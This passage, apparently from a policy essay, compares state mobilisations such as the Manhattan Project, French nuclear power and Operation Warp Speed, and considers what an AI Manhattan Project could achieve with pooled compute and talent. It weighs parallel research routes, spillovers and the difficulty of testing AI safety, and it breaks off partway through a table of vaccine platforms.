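Yang and Oppenheimer explain the missing demand with two market failures. Companies underinvest in research because competitors can copy some of the results. Companies and households also have little reason to buy clean technology, because other people bear most of the harm from their emissions. A crash research programme partly corrects the underinvestment but not the weak incentive to buy.

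Yang and Oppenheimer consider missing demand a much more serious problem than too little research. Without research subsidies, innovation still happens, but more slowly than it should. Without a tax, an emissions limit or a performance standard, firms may not use the resulting inventions. These measures also encourage research, because inventors then expect to find buyers. Yang and Oppenheimer point to the rapid gains in energy efficiency during the oil crises, when high prices had the same effect as a tax. They prefer performance standards to rules that require a particular device, which could exclude a better one.

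Research might one day make clean energy so cheap that nobody needs to regulate the alternative. Some solar projects now compete without help, but only after decades of subsidised demand, so they are poor evidence that research alone would be enough. It is also hard to get governments to adopt regulation and keep it. Yang and Oppenheimer wanted the United States to join the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, but it never did, and Canada later withdrew. Grossman also favours taxing conventional fuels, but doubts that American politicians would do it, given the fight over President Clinton's petrol tax rise of 4.3 cents a gallon.

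### When the state buys the energy

If energy programmes struggle because they lack a customer, they should work where the state can act as the customer. South Africa's government did this with synthetic fuel, buying most of it and making oil companies close some refining capacity. Yang and Oppenheimer thought such government control very unlikely in the United States or other industrialised economies.

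In March 1974, a few months after the oil embargo, French Prime Minister Pierre Messmer's government announced a rapid expansion of nuclear power. Électricité de France (EDF), the state-owned utility, ordered the reactors, ran them and sold the electricity. It eventually operated 58 pressurised water reactors. It began building more than 50 of them after the announcement, and about 40 started up in the 1980s. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from under a tenth to about three-quarters by 1990.

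EDF ordered reactors in long series, using three standard sizes based on an American design that France had licensed from Westinghouse. Because the technology already worked, France avoided the worst risks of the DARPA and Japanese computing programmes. Electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from a coal plant, so only EDF, and not individual households, had to decide whether to adopt nuclear power.

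Researchers disagree about how well the programme controlled its costs. Arnulf Grubler estimated in 2010 that the real construction cost per unit of capacity more than tripled between the first and last reactors. The French national audit office then published fuller accounts, and the economists Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque used them to find a much smaller increase, with some savings when EDF repeated a design. Under both estimates, later generations of reactors cost more to build than the early ones. A single customer can guarantee demand, but it can also keep buying at costs that would have deterred buyers in a competitive market.

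France is the best counterexample to a broad reading of Mowery and colleagues, because it shows that a state can mobilise for a long-lived civilian technology. It also supports their point about customers. French power stations moved away from oil quickly because one public body owned nearly all of them, while cars went on burning it because millions of separate owners decided what to drive.

### Agriculture, medicine and computing

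Mowery and colleagues offer three American examples of public support that worked without a single goal or a single customer. In agriculture, the federal government and the states shared the funding and control of research, and local stations adapted it to different soils and crops. Extension agents took the results to farmers, work that the Department of Agriculture first sponsored in the early twentieth century, when the boll weevil was destroying Southern cotton. Studies have consistently found high returns on the research. But established producers had too much influence over it, which favoured short-term work and made the system slow to adopt biotechnology.

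Biomedicine worked the other way round. The National Institutes of Health spent about 80% of its research budget in university and medical school laboratories, mostly on basic science, and relied largely on other scientists to judge which projects to fund. Companies developed most of the drugs, and they could count on sales because insurers and public programmes paid many of the bills. This was an expensive way to create demand, and it led American medicine to adopt new treatments quickly, sometimes before anyone knew whether they were worth the price.

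In computing, the government was an early customer but did not remain the only one. Military agencies paid high prices for the first semiconductors and computers, which let manufacturers improve them until civilian buyers were interested. To avoid depending on a single firm, the Pentagon often required a supplier to share its know-how with a second producer. Several agencies funded research at once, and nobody was in charge of the whole effort. Britain and France also had working prototypes of computer networks by the early 1970s, but the American network was larger and connected a wider range of institutions, whose early users helped to improve it.

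A state customer also has to know what to ask for. After 1971, Britain tried to run medical research on a "customer-contractor" principle, with the health department commissioning work from the Medical Research Council. The department lacked the expertise to design projects, and the government dropped the arrangement in 1981. The Manhattan Project avoided this problem because its military customer could say in a few words what it wanted.

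These examples are as selective as Grossman's failures, and they all took decades, which a government facing an emergency might not have. HIV vaccine researchers quoted by Mowery and colleagues say that a centralised mission is efficient when the way forward is fairly clear and much work remains, while dispersed research is better at finding a way forward.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme for AI in science, has much of the structure of the decentralised model, although the administration compared it to the Manhattan Project. President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), told the Department of Energy to build a shared platform of computers, scientific data and AI models, and to list at least 20 national challenges within 60 days. The department was to try to demonstrate the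 platform on at least one of them within 270 days. The overall aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

In February 2026 the Department of Energy published 26 challenges, ranging from fusion energy to particle physics and digitising old nuclear records. By July there were 33, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, objects that "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26". It wants the department to choose a handful of priorities with measurable outcomes and to decide whether the challenges or the platform comes first. It also notes that the challenges came largely from work already under way at the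 national laboratories.

The number of goals is only part of the difficulty. The table below lists five of the challenges, with targets from IFP's summaries. The last column is the author's judgement.

| Challenge | Numerical target | Who has to use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety paperwork at nuclear weapons sites | Halve planning and documentation time | The government |
| Response to nuclear threats | Hours instead of days | The government |
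| Nuclear power | At least twice as fast to deliver, operating costs down by more than half | Reactor builders and utilities |
| Electricity grid | Decisions 20–100 times faster, cost and reliability at least 10% better | Utilities and grid operators |
| Unified models of physics | None given | Physicists |

The paperwork and threat-response challenges follow the Manhattan pattern on a small scale. Each has a checkable goal, and the government can start using what it has paid for. The grid and nuclear power challenges look more like the energy programmes of the 1970s. Better software could shorten the design of a reactor, but utilities might still not order one.

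IFP gives the grid target as an improvement of at least 10%, but the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) gives it as "up to 10 percent", which even a tiny improvement would meet. The aim of doubling scientific productivity is even harder to assess, because there is no agreed unit for measuring it. The executive order also has the department revise its list of challenges every year, so the mission has no defined end.

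The Genesis Mission's funding is modest for a mobilisation. The order brought no new money and made the work subject to what Congress provides. The administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office that would support the mission. Both chambers rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, although a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for related work. About 15 federal agencies have together committed more than $5 billion. In July the Department of Energy (2026) counted more than $800 million in support from companies and other partners, including computing credits, access to AI models, expertise and some direct funding. FedScoop later put industry's share at $2.5 billion. The floor suggested earlier for a mobilisation programme, peak annual spending of 0.1% of GDP, would be around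 $30 billion for the United States. The federal and industry commitments together would reach about a quarter of that if they were all spent in one year.

In its first year, the mission mostly produced capacity for research. The department showed the platform in a pre-recorded video at a summit in July 2026. On the same day it selected 278 projects, and the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists universities as leading 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* gives the total as $250 million, an average of about $900,000 a project. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) reports that the department awarded another $159 million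 to 12 larger projects in October. Most of these teams have barely begun, so it is too early to judge their science.

Hundreds of small awards, mostly led by universities, are a sensible way to find out where AI helps in two dozen different fields, though they would be a strange way to build a bomb. Mowery and colleagues would probably recognise the method. IFP is right that Congress needs outcomes it can check, but cutting the list to one goal would make the programme resemble the Manhattan Project without giving it the same kind of problem. It would be better to drop the comparison and set a separate test for each challenge, with a named user who has agreed to try the result.

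### Could "safe AI" have a test of completion?

A government that wanted a Manhattan Project for safe AI would have to define when the project was finished. Mowery and colleagues discuss a similar requirement for technology prizes, which work only if the organisers can state a precise target and readily verify that someone has met it. One successful landing showed that people could reach the Moon, but no single demonstration can show that an AI system is safe, because safety covers everything the system might do, including in situations nobody has tried.

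Testing can still put a limit on the risk. Suppose that a system passes n independent tests without a failure, and that its true failure rate is p. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives the number of tests needed to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p:

n ≈ 3/p

To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a government would need about three million tests in a row without a failure. A system that failed once in a million uses and handled a billion requests a day would still fail about a thousand times a day. That might be acceptable if the failures were wrong train times, but not if they helped someone make a biological weapon. Three million tests would also be enough only if they resembled real use and the system behaved the same way in both. People trying to misuse a system will look for cases the tests left out.

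Narrower goals are more promising. A government could require a data centre secure enough that skilled attackers, given six months and a fixed budget, fail to steal a model from it. It could also ask for a method that finds faults outsiders have secretly planted in AI models. An observer could check either result. Meeting both goals would make AI safer but would not remove all the risk, and the tests would need repeating as attackers and models improved. Mowery and colleagues propose an approach for energy that might suit AI better than a fixed goal. The government would hold a competition to supply a technology for its own use, then run the winning entries on trial for a sustained period to learn about their safety and faults.

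A government could be the sole customer for AI in its own weapons or intelligence agencies, and could refuse anything that failed its tests. Most AI, however, has many developers and users, and much of the harm from a serious failure would fall on other people, which is the same gap in incentives that Yang and Oppenheimer describe for emissions. A company might therefore ignore a publicly funded safety method that made its product slower or more expensive, unless a regulator required it. A government that took over all AI development at home could order its own project to use the method, but could not order developers abroad to do so.

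## What pooled capital and pooled talent buy

A government with a clear goal often doesn't know which technical route will reach it. If it has enough money, it can pay for several at once and keep whichever works. Economists call these parallel approaches. Richard Nelson studied them in the late 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the Air Force, and published his best-known analysis of them in 1961.

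### The arithmetic of parallel approaches

Suppose that each route has a chance p of working, and that the routes succeed or fail independently. A government that funds n of them fails only if every one fails, so its chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.4, one route gives a 40% chance, three give 78% and five give 92%. Each extra route adds less than the one before, because it matters only when all the others have failed.

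*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts Nelson's own example, a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs the Air Force $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40% chance that the tests reveal a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor design can still be made to fly, but that takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes one design, choosing a poor one only if it has no good one. Those assumptions give the following averages.

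| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Five at once | $104 million | 42 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

Two prototypes cost less on average than one, because with a second, the Air Force can often avoid finishing a poor design. Three cost almost the same as one and deliver the aircraft nearly a year sooner. Beyond three, saving more time becomes expensive. Nelson assumed that the Air Force would pay $1 million to save a month, which makes three the best number, and calculated that at $10 million a month the best number would rise only to six.

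Scherer added the last row. Nelson had left out the option of building one prototype, testing it and starting another only if the first disappoints. This costs less than any of the parallel plans but takes longer. Funding everything at once is therefore mainly a way to save time, and a government in no hurry should usually try one approach at a time. Plans that mix the two can also do well. Scherer modelled projects with a 1% chance of success each and found that splitting them into two rounds was much more profitable than running them all together, since an early success made the second round unnecessary. Third and fourth rounds added little.

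The number of routes to fund depends heavily on how much is lost through delay, which Scherer measures by the benefits people would have enjoyed in the meantime. By that measure, a vaccine in a pandemic justifies far more duplication than a fighter aircraft in peacetime. Operation Warp Speed funded a portfolio of vaccines for this reason.

### Routes that fail together

The formula is wrong when the routes share a weakness. Suppose they all depend on one assumption that has an 80% chance of being true, and each route works half the time if it is. A single route still has a 40% chance of working, but adding more routes helps much less than the formula predicts.

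| Number of routes | Independent routes | Routes sharing one assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% |
| 5 | 92% | 77.5% |
| 10 | 99% | 79.9% |

The right-hand column cannot exceed 80%, however many routes are added. If five are already being pursued, a sixth route of the same kind would raise the chance of success from 77.5% to just under 79%. A route with only a 20% chance of working would raise it to 82%, provided it didn't depend on the shared assumption. A government may therefore do better to add an idea that most experts think inferior, if that idea would fail for different reasons.

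One well-funded office can afford to try more technical routes than several small ones, but the same few people choose them all. Scherer notes that a single organisation may favour the same broad technical approach in all its trials, which makes them more likely to fail together. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme had this weakness, since it could choose between several kinds of hardware but needed expert systems to work on all of them.

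### Uranium and plutonium

The Manhattan Project needed fuel for a bomb. One option was uranium-235, but it makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes enormous effort. The other was plutonium, which a reactor makes from the common kind of uranium. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms, and the two candidates were graphite and heavy water.

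In May 1942 five routes remained: three ways of separating uranium (gaseous diffusion, electromagnets and centrifuges) and two types of reactor. Officials expected each to cost about $100 million. By Scherer's account, the routes changed rank several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the two favourites were gaseous diffusion and centrifuges. Less than a year later, the project cancelled its centrifuge plant because the machines had proved intractable, so a government that had backed only those two routes would have had one left.

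Ord gives the following breakdown of what the United States eventually spent.

| What the money paid for | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Separating uranium by gaseous diffusion (K-25) | 26% |
| Separating uranium with electromagnets (Y-12) | 24% |
| Making plutonium at full scale (Hanford) | 20% |
| Separating uranium by thermal diffusion (S-50) | 1% |
| Making plutonium on a trial scale (X-10) | 1% |
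| Everything else at Oak Ridge, where K-25, Y-12, S-50 and X-10 stood | 8% |
| Designing the bombs (Los Alamos) | 4% |
| Research in other places | 4% |
| Adapting bombers and training their crews | 4% |
| Special materials for running the plants | 5% |
| Producing heavy water | 1% |
| Government administration | 2% |

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) advised the Air Force to use parallel approaches above all when the advance sought was large, nobody knew which alternative was best, and a prototype was cheap compared with the finished system. The bomb met the first two conditions, but the United States kept paying for rival routes long after the cheap stage, even building full-size factories. K-25 alone cost nearly five times the 1942 estimate for a whole route, and construction made up 89% of its cost.

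By Ord's figures, K-25 cost about as much as two and a half days of American war spending, so it would have paid for itself in money alone if it had ended the war three days sooner. However, Ord thinks it is unclear whether the Soviet attack on Manchuria would have been enough to make Japan surrender without the bombs.

The uranium and plutonium routes also had different weaknesses, so pursuing both reduced the risk of failure. The simplest type of bomb fires one piece of fuel at another down a gun barrel. Plutonium from a reactor contains traces of plutonium-240, which would have started the chain reaction too early in this design and made the bomb fizzle, but uranium didn't have this problem. Without the uranium from Oak Ridge, the United States would have had to rely entirely on implosion.

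Some of the separation methods were more useful in combination. Late in the war engineers realised that each worked best at a different stage of enrichment, and began passing uranium from one plant to the next. Thermal diffusion could never have reached weapons grade by itself, but it was an efficient first step and took only 1% of the budget. The formula leaves out this kind of gain because it treats every route as either a success or a failure.

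Every uranium plant, however, depended on the same assumption about how the bomb would work. For two years the American scientists considered only a bomb that used slow neutrons. Such a bomb would have blown itself apart before much of the uranium could react. Building more plants could not have corrected this error, and the Americans learned of it from the British.

### Five countries and their mistakes

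Ord describes the wartime race for the bomb as "something of a natural experiment", because all five major powers tried to build one. The experiment is rough, since the countries differed in wealth, raw materials and how the war was going for them. But physicists in each country worked on the same problems largely without seeing each other's work, so their errors can be compared.

| Country | Early strengths | What held it back |
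|---|---|---|
| United States | Best reactor layout in 1939, idea of a plutonium bomb in 1940 | A stalled committee, and two years on slow neutrons |
| Britain | Fast-neutron bomb and a small estimate of the fuel needed, 1940 | Wrong measurement of graphite |
| Germany | Idea of a plutonium bomb in 1940, promising reactor results by April 1942 | Wrong measurement of graphite, inefficient reactor layouts, loss of scientists |
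| Soviet Union | Saw the need for fast neutrons, measured graphite correctly | Wrong reactor layout until 1943, German invasion, little uranium |
| Japan | Official support from 1941 | Little uranium and a small programme |

The American delay was mostly a failure of organisation. In 1941 Lyman Briggs, the head of the Uranium Committee, received a British report explaining how a uranium bomb could work and filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The report, by the MAUD committee, grew out of a calculation by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain. A French physicist had published an estimate in 1939 that a bomb would need 44 tons of uranium, or 13 with a reflector around it to keep neutrons in. Frisch and Peierls considered fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 and thought a pound or two would be enough.

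The MAUD committee raised the estimate of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb to 10 kg. The Hiroshima bomb held 64 kg of uranium, about four-fifths of it uranium-235, though it would have worked with less. The committee's cost estimates were much less accurate. It estimated that a plant able to fuel ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. Running costs per bomb were about 70 times the committee's figure.

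When the Americans didn't reply, Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why. He discovered what Briggs had done and took the results to Ernest Lawrence, a leading experimental physicist at Berkeley, and they pressed Washington to act. The MAUD committee's underestimate of the cost may have helped them, since few governments would have agreed to pay the real amount.

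German physicists' measurements underestimated how well graphite would work as a moderator, perhaps because their samples were impure. Once they had ruled graphite out, nobody had a reason to test it again. Soviet physicists had published the correct result in an American journal in 1940, but the Germans seem not to have noticed. They turned to heavy water, which came mainly from one plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

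The Soviet team made a different mistake by considering only reactors in which uranium and moderator form an even mixture. They calculated correctly that such a reactor wouldn't run on natural uranium, and concluded that they couldn't build a reactor until they could enrich uranium. Szilard had found a better arrangement in July 1939, within a few days of starting to look, by spacing lumps of uranium through the moderator in a lattice. Spies reported in 1943 that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium, and Soviet physicists then thought of the lattice almost at once. The Germans mostly experimented with layers and didn't try a lattice until February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

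None of these errors came from a shortage of money. Germany spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. Repeating a measurement or sketching a different reactor would have been cheap, but somebody had to suspect that the first answer was wrong, and the people who had reached it were badly placed to do so. In most cases the correction came from another country. The British told the Americans about fast neutrons, the Americans told the British about graphite, and spies told the Soviets that reactors could run on natural uranium.

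Putting able people in one project lets them help each other, but it can also leave a shared mistake in place because no separate team has done the work independently. The Allies benefited from both arrangements, as the British and American programmes began separately and later combined. A single Allied programme from 1939 might have made progress sooner or spent longer on slow neutrons.

### Why scientists were scarcer than money

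The Atomic Heritage Foundation told Ord that between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists worked on the American bomb, perhaps a third to a half of them at Los Alamos. About 500,000 people worked on the project at some point, many of them briefly because conditions were poor. Construction workers who left could be replaced, but there was only one supply of nuclear physicists, and radar and other war research drew on it too.

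The United States owed much of its own supply of scientists to a large network of well-funded universities, and some of the rest to emigration from Nazi Germany. Ten physicists and four chemists who had won or would win Nobel prizes left Germany shortly after Hitler took power. The emigrants included half of the German nuclear physicists whose work other scientists had cited before 1933. Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory, had personally warned Hitler about the damage. The emigration weakened the German programme and strengthened the British and American ones.

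Money could partly make up for the shortage of talent. With unlimited time, a few good physicists could have worked out the best way to separate uranium isotopes before anyone built a plant. The Manhattan Project instead built plants for several methods, using construction and routine work to replace some of the insight it could not buy. This works only where scientists already know enough to specify a plant, so it could not have produced the design for the implosion bomb.

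### Groves, Oppenheimer and the fence

General Leslie Groves, an army engineer who had just overseen the building of the Pentagon, controlled the whole project's money, sites, contracts and security. In autumn 1942 he chose Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist with no experience of running anything large, to direct the laboratory that would design the bomb. Oppenheimer decided what the scientists at Los Alamos worked on and who led each group, but other scientists, who also answered to Groves, ran the reactor research in Chicago and the separation research in New York and Berkeley.

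Groves at first wanted the Los Alamos scientists to join the army. Several scientists Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected that officers could not settle scientific questions by rank, and the laboratory opened in 1943 under civilian management. The University of California ran it under contract, while a military commander looked after the site and its guards.

The arrangement was tested hardest in 1944, when measurements at Los Alamos showed that the plutonium gun wouldn't work. Oppenheimer dropped it and reorganised the laboratory around implosion within weeks, and Groves found him the extra people and materials. Neither could easily have done the other's part, and the change would have taken longer if Oppenheimer had needed a committee's approval or Groves had needed a new appropriation.

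Groves and Oppenheimer disagreed about secrecy. Groves believed in compartmentalisation, in which each person knows only what the job requires. This was practical at Oak Ridge and Hanford, because an operator could watch a dial without knowing what the plant made. At Los Alamos it would have kept explosives experts from hearing about problems that only they could solve. Oppenheimer insisted on open discussion among the scientific staff, including a regular colloquium on the laboratory's main problems, and Groves accepted this somewhat reluctantly. In return, the scientists lived on an isolated mesa, with their mail censored and their travel strictly limited.

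At Los Alamos, the main security barrier was in effect around the laboratory, and people inside could discuss their work with each other. This probably sped up the design, although there was no equivalent laboratory with internal compartments to compare it with. It also meant that any spy who got inside could learn about a very wide range of the work.

Ord calls Groves's appointment a major turning point and describes him as an amazingly quick and effective administrator. The change in pace after September 1942 is striking, but Groves received the top priority rating and a vast budget at the same time, and Briggs had neither. A more forceful Briggs might have got both sooner, so individuals did matter, but it is impossible to tell from the American record how much of the difference was due to Groves himself rather than the powers that came with the job.

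### What remains after the emergency

Supporters of big programmes often claim that the public gets its money back through new industries. Two recent studies measure this for the United States and reach quite different results.

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) examines the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran most American war research outside the armed forces, including early work on fission. Between 1940 and 1945, it signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion at 2022 prices. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

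Gross and Sampat divided the country's patents into clusters by county and field of technology. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded and tracked the number of patents from 1930 to 1970. Before the war, clusters that would later receive a lot of OSRD research were growing no faster than those that would receive little, but afterwards they grew faster. A doubling of the OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970.

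The most dramatic case was Middlesex County in Massachusetts, home of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and its wartime radar laboratory. OSRD funded nearly half of the county's communications patents in the 1940s. The county's patenting in that field rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell to its old level, and by 1965 was more than ten times as high as before the war. Most of the later growth across the country came from people and companies that had taken no part in the war work, including new firms and firms that moved in. Continued federal funding helped but doesn't explain the pattern.

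OSRD didn't choose its contractors at random, so the favoured places might have grown anyway. The matching trends before 1940 are evidence against this. So is the way OSRD picked its subjects, which was for military use within a few years, with little thought to civilian markets. Competition between clusters is a bigger problem. If a radar engineer moves to Boston and stays, Boston gains and another city loses, so the 20% and 30% figures measure the gap between clusters, not the country's total gain. However, Gross and Sampat find that American patenting rose relative to foreign patenting in the technologies OSRD had funded, which suggests that at least part of the gain was new.

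The space programme left much less behind. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) compares manufacturing from 1947 to 1992 in places that were well suited to space work and places that weren't. To avoid relying on NASA's own choice of contractors, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA files on Soviet space technology to work out what going to space required. They then searched American patents for the counties and industries that had been doing such work before Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, was launched in 1957.

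Kantor explains in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that the favoured industries grew by 35 to 50% relative to others. They hired more people and built more plant, but showed little sign of becoming more productive. Neither other industries in the same county nor neighbouring counties benefited. Each dollar of spending added about 30 cents of output. Kantor and Whalley called the economic effects "meaningful" in a 2023 draft of the study, but "only modest" in the published version.

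Both results can be right, because one study counts patents and the other factory output, and a region could gain in one without the other. Kantor's explanation is that Apollo combined existing ideas and produced few new ones, whereas OSRD pushed electronics and communications well beyond what had been done before. OSRD also spread its work over hundreds of contractors and many problems, so it wasn't a single-mission programme by the definition used here. When the main theory is settled, a mobilisation is therefore most likely to reach its goal but least likely to discover something that other industries can use. Whalley argues that people should judge a mission by the value of completing it, and he is surely right about most programmes of this kind.

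Pooling talent also takes it away from other work. The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that the supply of scientists and engineers responds slowly to demand, so much of any increase in federal research spending goes into higher salaries. Private employers then pay more for the same people and do less research. He estimated that ignoring the rise in salaries could make federal research spending look 30 to 50% more effective than it is. The rise was especially large for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whom defence programmes compete to hire.

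Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen compared defence research across rich countries and found, on balance, the opposite of crowding-out. In their data, 10% more publicly funded research went with about 5% more private research. Companies may have built on government-funded research or shared the cost of laboratories with the government. But most of the changes they studied were ordinary budget changes, which leave universities time to train more researchers. A programme of three or four years is too short for that, and Gross and Sampat report that even during the war OSRD found research talent scarcer than funding. Crowding-out is therefore likely to be worst in the most urgent programmes.

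### What a state could add to AI

A government mobilising for AI would be joining companies that already outspend every past mobilisation. The Manhattan Project's annual spending peaked at 0.4% of American GDP. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the same share today at about $122 billion a year, and growth since then has raised it to perhaps $125 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to the Financial Times's count after first-quarter results. That is nearly six times the Manhattan Project equivalent and about five times the inflation-adjusted cost of the whole Apollo programme.

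The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' effort. Their capital spending covers data centres, chips, networks and power equipment worldwide, along with things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But it leaves out most salaries and electricity bills, while the Manhattan figure includes the cost of running the plants. Even half the total would be almost three times as large as a Manhattan-sized programme. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes industry-wide AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the growth of AI.

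The companies haven't pooled their computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Some of the rest belongs to other leading developers such as Google, and much of it serves ordinary customers. A government could order more of it into one project, but other users would have to give it up.

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run such a project could manage, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). They first assumed that the project would spend about $244 billion a year for three years, with four-fifths going to chips that improve by 30% a year, and would run the chips for 100 days at 40% of their capacity. This gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Separately, they extended the trend in sales by Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, and assumed that the project would get nearly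 all the chips installed in the United States. This gives the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

Such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought this feasible because American companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could claim equipment and power under the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first.

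Some of these assumptions are generous. The $244 billion is 0.8% of GDP, the share that NASA's entire budget reached at its peak, whereas Apollo itself took 0.4%. Using Apollo's share would halve the first result. Berg and Ho also assume full political support, and they acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply and that a sudden rise in demand would raise prices. The end-of-2027 date is now outdated, because there is no longer time for three years of spending before then.

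Their estimate for pooling alone has held up better, because pooling needs no new money. Bringing existing computers under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. Training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so this equals roughly one year of growth. A year could matter a great deal in a close race, but a government could gain it only once and would then face the same construction times as everyone else. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and notes that some of the largest data centres take four or five. Developers also have to test their methods at intermediate sizes before risking a very large run, and Berg and Ho point out that these tests take time however many chips are available.

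A state might do more good by funding alternative approaches. The leading companies compete fiercely, but they all train large neural networks using ever more data and computing power. If that approach has a hidden limit, or a safety problem that nobody can solve, they will probably all run into it. The companies are closer to the right-hand column of the earlier table than to the left. Research on alternatives is cheap compared with a data centre, but companies have little reason to fund methods that may take ten years to pay off. Merging the laboratories would not widen the range of methods and could easily narrow it.

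People would be harder to pool than chips. The normal federal pay scale stops just under $200,000 a year, while leading AI researchers can earn millions. The government could get around this by hiring through contractors, as it did at Los Alamos. It caps the pay it will reimburse for contractors' employees, but agencies can make exceptions for scarce specialists. Money may still not be enough, because an AI researcher who dislikes a government project can resign and join a company abroad, whereas physicists in 1943 were motivated by the war and had few other places to work on fission.

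Secret work also requires security clearances. The highest level usually takes months to obtain, and the government generally gives it only to citizens. Many of the best AI researchers in the United States aren't citizens. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 slightly more of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China than in the United States. Some of them have since become citizens, but a strict citizenship rule would still exclude a large part of the workforce, who could then work for someone else.

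The Manhattan Project accepted the security risk of employing foreign-born scientists. Fermi was officially an enemy alien for the first ten months of America's war with Italy, while he led the experiments that prepared the way for the first reactor. Groves's officers distrusted Szilard enough to have him followed. Both kept working because the project had no one to replace them.

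## Programmes that build protection: vaccines, biodefence and AI safety research

A programme that builds a safeguard usually alarms other countries less than a weapons programme does. A government that learns of a rival's vaccine has little reason to feel threatened and may want to copy it. A vaccine also benefits people who contributed nothing to the programme, because a disease spreads more slowly once most people are immune.

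Some protective programmes create risks of their own. Rivals fear a missile shield because a country that has one could attack without worrying much about retaliation. Biodefence laboratories have to handle dangerous germs, and the FBI concluded that an American army biodefence scientist had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

Weak demand is a more common problem. The US government still valued the atomic bomb after the war that prompted its development, but few people want a vaccine against a disease that has disappeared.

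### Operation Warp Speed

The Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 as a partnership between the health and defence departments. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, led the science and General Gustave Perna handled logistics, much as Oppenheimer and Groves had divided their work. Perna (2021) later told senators that the operation was "the greatest public-private partnership in modern times".

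Much of the science had already been done. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* reports that the American biotechnology company Moderna and government scientists settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after China shared the virus's genetic sequence. The first volunteer received it by 16 March, two months before Warp Speed began.

The vaccine used messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make one of the virus's proteins so that the immune system learns to recognise it. *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* traces the method to decades of research on stabilising mRNA and on the tiny fat particles that carry it into cells. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* reports that investors had also supported Moderna and BioNTech, Pfizer's German partner, for about ten years while neither had a product to sell. Because of this earlier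 research and investment, vaccine developers were already on what Levin and Maas call the runway.

*Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, lists three criteria for choosing vaccines. A candidate needed good data from animals or early human trials. It had to be able to enter large trials between July and November 2020. Its maker also had to show that it could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. Officials planned to back eight vaccines, two on each of four platforms (general methods of making a vaccine), but announced six, on three platforms.

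| Platform | Companies | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Pfizer/BioNTech, Moderna | Both authorised in December 2020 |
| Harmless virus carrying a gene from the coronavirus | Janssen, AstraZeneca | Janssen authorised in February 2021, AstraZeneca never |
| Purified viral protein | Novavax, Sanofi/GSK | Novavax authorised in July 2022, Sanofi/GSK never |

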